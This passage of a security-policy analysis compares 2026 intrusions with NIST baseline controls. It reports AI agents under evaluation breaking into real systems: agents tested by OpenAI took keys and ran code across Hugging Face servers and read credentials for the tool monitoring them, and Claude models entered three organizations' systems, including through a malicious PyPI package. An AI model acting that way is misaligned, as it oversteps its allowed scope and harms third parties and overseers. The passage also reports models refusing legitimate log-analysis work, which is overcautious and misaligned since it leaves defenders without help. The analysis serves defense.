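- a collection of 136 keys, stored together so that one permission opened them all
- a key for the company's private network, with which it enrolled 181 devices
- a credential shared by several clusters, which made it administrator of two of them within one second

No employee was signing in during these steps, so MFA for employees didn't apply. The relevant controls were checks on uploaded input (SI-10) and least privilege, both part of NIST's moderate baseline. The catalog's wording doesn't require a company to split up 136 keys, but a machine that processes datasets clearly didn't need most of them.

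Hugging Face had some of these controls in place. According to Delinea, permission rules blocked 84 operations against the credential store and cluster keys, and network rules kept the agent away from the main production database. A list of permitted addresses also blocked its first attempts to reach cloud credentials. But no policy prevented the creation of highly privileged programs on a cluster, and the shared credential had full administrator rights everywhere.

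Better input checks would have blocked the dataset route, but a company can't count on finding every such fault before an attacker does. Least privilege would probably have limited the damage even if the fault remained. A separate, limited credential for each cluster would have given the agent access to only one cluster at a time.

The agents did less damage than their access allowed. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently connected to the test they were trying to pass. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or published software.

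Hugging Face's detection software, which uses language models to sort alerts, linked the signals to a single attack. But the alert was not marked as critical, so it did not page the on-call team. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying that it lost "precious time" as a result.

In response, Hugging Face fixed the faults, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters. Serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Replacing credentials was probably the largest job, and it extended to clusters the agent had never entered. When many systems share long-lived secrets, a company can't easily prove which ones an intruder left alone. Tailscale, whose network software used the stolen key, wrote that workload identity and safer defaults could have reduced the risk.

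### Three organizations that had not noticed

The OpenAI announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints, which are network addresses that anyone can use without signing in.

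At the first organization, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. At another, a model found credentials on a debugging page the company had left open to the internet, and exploited a well-known type of flaw in how the application handled database queries.

The remaining organization was a security company that the model had not targeted. A malicious package that the model published on PyPI stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them was the company's scanner, which installs new packages to look for malware. The model used credentials in the scanner's environment to get further into the company's systems. Four months earlier, LiteLLM had made the same mistake of giving a security scanner access to secrets it didn't need.

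All three NIST baselines have rules against commonly used passwords and require organizations to decide what users may do without signing in. These rules, together with the moderate baseline's input checks, would probably have been enough to protect the two organizations that a model attacked directly. MFA would have helped wherever a weak password gave access, but not at addresses that required no sign-in. If the security company had applied least privilege to its scanner, the malicious package would have had access to nothing worth stealing.

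None of these controls can have been fully in force on the systems the models entered. Anthropic didn't name the organizations, so nobody else can check which rules applied to them or whether they had claimed to follow those rules.

The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27. The two it could reach had not detected anything. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes that stored logs are of little use unless something triggers a review. This supports requiring log analysis, which the European ETSI standard only recommends. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems but didn't know who was behind it, so the firm's statement that the companies in that matter failed to identify the activity themselves is too broad.

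### Whether basic controls would have sufficed

Many security specialists see these incidents as failures to take well-known precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports researchers' view that the July attack was loud, used old techniques and should have been stopped. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told CNBC that it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". He seems to have meant some of the four accounts on other services that OpenAI's models also entered, so his remark is weaker evidence about Hugging Face itself.

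The details of the incidents largely support this reading. A shared administrator credential, a scanner with access to publishing secrets and a public web page that displays credentials are all old mistakes. Delinea makes the same argument, although it sells products for these problems.

Others think automated attackers have made old mistakes more damaging. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the attack very sophisticated and expects the best models, without extra safeguards, to find any exploit that exists. He quotes Hugging Face's lesson that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, points out that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A human intruder could have found the same route but might have given up first.

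An attacker who tries more paths is more likely to get in. Suppose each path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. An attacker who tries 100 paths has about a 10% chance of getting in, while one who tries 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%. If better controls lowered the odds to 1 in 100,000 per path, the attacker with 5,000 tries would have about a 5% chance. Real paths aren't independent, since many can rely on the same credential or be blocked by the same rule. But the example suggests that automation makes basic controls more valuable and a few remaining gaps much more dangerous.

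Speed affects controls that need a person's judgment far more than automatic ones, because people respond more slowly. The rules that refused 84 operations worked immediately, with nobody watching. According to Axios, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about the company's agents on June 27, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. The attack on Hugging Face began 12 days later, and the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

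Current baselines contain little about response times on this scale. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must audit access to model weights at least every six months, which is about 40 times as long as the July intrusion lasted. California allows 15 days to report an incident. Such intervals were reasonable for checking whether an organization's rules still fit its staff, but they are too long for a defender who has to cancel a credential before an agent uses it.

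Defenders can use automation too. Hugging Face had AI agents analyze the attack logs and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands, and then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run itself. OpenAI has since accepted Hugging Face into its trusted access program. Such vetted access is much more useful if a company arranges it before an attack.

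The first reading seems right about which controls were missing, and the second about how completely and how fast a company now has to apply them. Together, they support changing how baselines measure success more than they support creating a new catalog of controls. For example, a rule could set a maximum time for cancelling a stolen credential, and a simulated attack could test whether a company meets it. The question is far from settled. Specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) say that OpenAI's technical report on the breach leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

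These controls may not be easy to implement. OpenAI has a large security staff and sells models that find security flaws, yet agents it was testing read 956 secrets stored inside the company, including credentials for the tool that was monitoring them.

### What the comparison shows

Public incidents are a poor sample of all attacks. According to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), Mercor was the first victim of the LiteLLM compromise to confirm a breach, although thousands of companies were probably exposed. The organizations in Anthropic's report would probably still not know about the attacks if Anthropic hadn't looked for them. Hugging Face published far more about its mistakes than companies usually do, so its mistakes get more attention.

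The comparison probably overrepresents attacks that were easy to detect or that somebody had a reason to announce. A state that copied model weights without leaving a trace would not appear here, and it might have defeated every basic control. The comparison also omits attacks that good controls stopped and thefts of API keys for resale, although such thefts are probably far more common than any of these cases.

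| Attack | What let the intruder in | Control that SP 800-53 names | In force? | Would it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Not disclosed | Least privilege, key management | Incomplete | Unknown, but stolen tokens would have opened less |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A publishing token that a scanner could read | Least privilege | No | Almost certainly |
| Mercor, March 2026 | A malicious version of LiteLLM; later steps unclear | Approved software only | Unknown | Yes, if it covered individual versions |
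| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's access and a guessed location | Access enforcement | Apparently not for this model | Probably |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A dataset that ran code, then stored credentials | Input checks, least privilege | Partly | Would probably have contained it |
| Two organizations in Anthropic's report | Weak passwords, open endpoints, exposed credentials | Password rules, limits on use without sign-in, input checks | Not fully | Probably |
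| Security company in Anthropic's report | A malicious package, then the scanner's credentials | Least privilege | Not for the scanner | Would probably have contained it |

SP 800-53 has a relevant control for all seven rows, but this is unsurprising because the catalog has more than a thousand controls and enhancements, and anyone who already knows how an attack happened can find one that fits. The fourth column is more informative. The public evidence does not show that the relevant control was fully in force in any of the seven attacks, and in six of them that control could have prevented or contained the attack.

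Three of the seven rows are also linked, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. A scanner with too much access contributed to the LiteLLM compromise. That compromise led to the Mercor breach, which reportedly helped the Discord group find Mythos.

It is not clear that MFA would have stopped any of the seven attacks, and it was obviously relevant only to the one involving weak passwords. MFA still matters, because Microsoft's figures suggest that it stops a huge number of ordinary password attacks, which rarely become news. But a company that has already given its staff hardware keys would probably gain more from removing long-lived secrets from its servers and build systems than from making sign-in stricter.
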